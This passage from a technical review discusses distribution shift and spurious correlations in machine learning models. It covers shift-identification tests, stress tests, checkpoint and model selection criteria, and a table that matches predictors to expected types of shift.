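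Counts of V and Y do not help predict changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest group of Waterbirds images. PDE, an existing method, had slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change.

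All these checks test for conditional independence. P(Y | V) is stable if the outcome doesn't depend on the site among people with the same V, and P(X | Y, V) is stable if the input doesn't depend on the site among people with the same V and the same outcome. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues used such tests in two medical applications (*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, 2022) and found some shifts that were more complex than researchers often assume. Developers can therefore expect some real shifts to fit neither family.

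### When no outcomes are available

Without target outcomes, the developer has to ask why V and Y are related in the training data. If the reason is biological, P(Y | V) may well be the same in deployment. Blaas and colleagues give the example of knowing that people of the same age have the same risk of a heart condition in two countries. If the relation comes from how staff select or refer patients, it can change with their procedures.

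*DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes a model that detects discussions of end-of-life goals in clinical notes. The training notes come from palliative care specialists and from a random sample of emergency admissions, so these discussions are much more common in the specialists' notes. If the specialists' service starts to screen patients at random, the rate in their notes will fall. A developer who knows how the notes were collected can foresee this shift, and the paper recommends drawing the causal graph before collecting any data.

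Unlabeled inputs can provide some evidence too. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a procedure that classifies a shift from images alone:

1. Compare the new images with a reference set, using both the diagnostic model's outputs and the features of a network trained without diagnostic labels.
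2. If either differs, estimate the new disease rate from the outputs and resample the reference set to match it.
3. If the features no longer differ, call the change a prevalence shift. If they still differ, call it a covariate shift, or a mixed shift if resampling removed a difference in the outputs.

The researchers created shifts by resampling chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 1,000 images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and, on average, 85% of mixed shifts. It has to compare both outputs and features because each comparison misses some changes. On chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women, while comparing features detected 85% with 250 images and all of them with 1,000.

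The procedure can't distinguish a change in patients from a change in equipment, although the two require different responses. A model that receives V can withstand a change in the patient mix, but a new type of scanner may change P(X | Y, V). Recorded patient data can help distinguish the two kinds of change, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that such data alone don't reveal a prevalence shift.

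The three categories also leave out the spurious family. In the cow example, body shape and background agree in 74% of source images and 26% of target images, while half the images show cows in both. The procedure would probably report a covariate shift, which by definition leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. But the same picture of a camel-like shape on grass is much less likely to show a cow in the target than in the source.

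A developer who knows that P(X | Y, V) is fixed can infer the reversal from the fall from 74% to 26%. The correction by Sun and colleagues depends on this assumption, because it attributes every change in the inputs to the joint distribution of Y and V. The correction fails if an unrecorded cause can also shift. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* shows that different shifts can then produce identical covariates.

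### Stress tests

A developer who can't predict the shift can still measure how much it would hurt performance. A stress test applies a finished model to a series of test sets with different links between V and Y. The developer builds these sets by sampling different numbers of held-out cases from each combination of V and Y, then plots performance against the strength of the link. For a spurious shift, the developer keeps P(Y) fixed across the test sets, while for a causal shift, the developer changes P(V) and keeps P(Y | V) fixed.

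In the cow example, a model that follows the background and one that follows body shape would perform equally well if the background matched the animal in 80% of images. The developer can then ask whether the match rate is likely to fall below 80% in deployment.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* automates such tests. It trained models with log α at −0.6 and tested them at values from −1 to 1. Across that test range, the share of positive texts rose from 9% to 91% in one source and fell by the same amount in the other. For ERM models, a straight line in the shift parameter predicted worst-group accuracy closely, with R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) at 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three main datasets.

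This close fit follows largely from arithmetic. Resampling changes how common each combination of outcome and source is, but it doesn't change a model's accuracy within a combination, apart from sampling error. The overall accuracy for any link is therefore

accuracy = Σ P_t(y, v) · (accuracy among cases with outcome y and covariate v)

Within one source, accuracy changes linearly with the share of positive texts. The formula also suggests that "worst group" in this paper means the source where the model is least accurate. If it meant the worst combination of outcome and source, the scores would hardly have changed with the link. The worst-group scores in the toolkit's benchmark of 18 methods are probably defined the same way.

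When V and Y are both binary, developers can measure accuracy once in each of the four combinations of V and Y and use the formula to calculate the whole line. Only measures that compare cases across combinations, such as AUC, require the resampled test sets. Like the stress test, the calculation assumes that P(X | Y, V) will not change.

Accuracy on data like the training data did not predict accuracy after the shift. Models trained with the same settings but different random seeds had similar worst-group accuracy before the shift and widely scattered accuracy after it. The shift parameter predicts how far a given model's accuracy will fall, with high R² values, but it doesn't show which of several models to choose. The evidence on choosing between models is limited because there were only five runs per dataset.

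*DeconDTN-Toolkit* recommends monitoring the link in incoming data and reading the expected performance off the fitted line. Monitoring the link requires known outcomes for at least some new cases. The researchers tested only one direction of the training link and note that results may differ in the other.

### Can a better checkpoint rescue ordinary training?

The same paper examined whether ERM produces a robust model at some point during training. The researchers saved each model 10 times during training and measured its accuracy with the original link and with the link reversed. Accuracy with the original link was high from early on, while accuracy with the reversed link rose slowly or fell. The two accuracies were not close at any checkpoint, so even choosing the checkpoint with the shifted test data could not have closed the gap.

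This is a demanding standard, because accuracy with the original link includes the benefit of the shortcut. Even a cow classifier that ignored the background would fall 10 points short of it. Some checkpoints may therefore have been better than others. But the result suggests that stopping training at the right moment can't replace balancing the data or changing the training in some other way.

### How model selection can undo robustness

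A developer who keeps the version of a model that scores best on held-out source data may discard the robust one, because those data contain the shortcut too. The table compares five possible scores for the two cow classifiers:

| Score used for selection | Follows background | Follows shape | Selected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 90% | 80% | Background |
| Source accuracy for the worse class | 90% | 80% | Background |
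| Source accuracy for the worse location | 90% | 80% | Background |
| Source accuracy in the worst combination of class and location | 0% | 80% | Shape |
| Accuracy on the reversed target | 10% | 80% | Shape |

In all nine main experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, selecting the method with the higher source accuracy would also have meant choosing ERM over invariant risk minimization, even though invariant risk minimization performed better after the reversal.

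Wrong labels can make source accuracy misleading. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) studied satellite images with a shortcut and some wrong labels, and found that models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Accuracy on the line returned when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) compares selecting models by average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy, and uses worst-class accuracy when there are no group labels. Worst-class accuracy can help if a shortcut mostly harms one class, but in the cow example it harms both equally. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* selected models by worst-group accuracy. If its groups were sources, this corresponds to the third row of the table and may have favored models that used the shortcut.

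Selecting by the worst combination requires V only for the validation data, but the estimate can be noisy. In a validation set of 200 cow and camel images, each rare combination would have about 10 images, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Makar and colleagues' two-step cross-validation avoids relying on a single small group by testing for dependence on V and then comparing weighted errors.

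Worst-group accuracy is also the wrong score for a causal shift. In the screening example, the model with age estimates a 47% risk for young patients who test positive. With a cutoff of 50%, it classifies every young patient as healthy, so its accuracy among young patients who are ill is zero. The model without age has a worst-group accuracy of 70%, so this score would select it. Yet the model with age has the correct probabilities at both sites and is slightly more accurate overall, at 88.0% against 87.2% at the hospital and 82.0% against 81.8% at the clinic. The developer should instead select a model on source data with a score that rewards accurate probabilities, such as log loss. If the clinic's age mix is known, the developer can weight the validation cases to match it.

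A developer with labeled target data does not have to guess the shift, and a few dozen cases would be enough to tell the two cow classifiers apart. The developer should keep other target cases for the final evaluation, because the chosen model's score on the cases used to select it will tend to be too high. A model chosen this way may also suit only that target. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, a model trained on the target environment scored extremely well there, but it relied completely on that environment's spurious correlation and would have transferred very poorly.

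### Matching the predictor to the shift

The table lists the predictor with the best-supported claim for each situation. The first five rows assume that P(X | Y, V) is stable.

| Expected shift | Available data | Predictor | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(V) changes, P(Y given V) is stable | V for every new case, with values that also occur in training | Model with X and V as inputs | Proof and simulations |
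| P(V) changes, P(Y given V) is stable | V in training and the target's mix of V, but not V for each new case | Average of that model's predictions, weighted by P_t(v given x) | Exact formula |
| P(V given Y) changes, P(Y) is stable | V in training, with every combination of V and Y present | Model trained on balanced or weighted data | Proof if X contains a separate sign of Y, and benchmark tests |
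| P(V given Y) changes, P(Y) is stable | No V, but environments where the shortcut varies and class proportions don't | Invariant risk minimization | Experiments with designed environments, with mixed results elsewhere |
| P(Y given V) and P(Y) both change | V for every new case, and target records of V and Y or many unlabeled target cases | Model with X and V, corrected for the new P(Y given V) | Exact formula if P(Y given V) is known, simulations if it is estimated |
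| P(X given Y and V) changes | Labeled target cases | Model refitted or recalibrated on the target | Direct measurement at that site |
| An unrecorded cause shifts | Proxies, many training environments and a batch of unlabeled target cases | Model that adapts its covariates or coefficients | Simulations, with gains from small to moderate on two real datasets |
| Unknown, with no reason to distrust a particular feature | Source data only | Ordinary training on all features, followed by a stress test | Tests on 16 tabular tasks |
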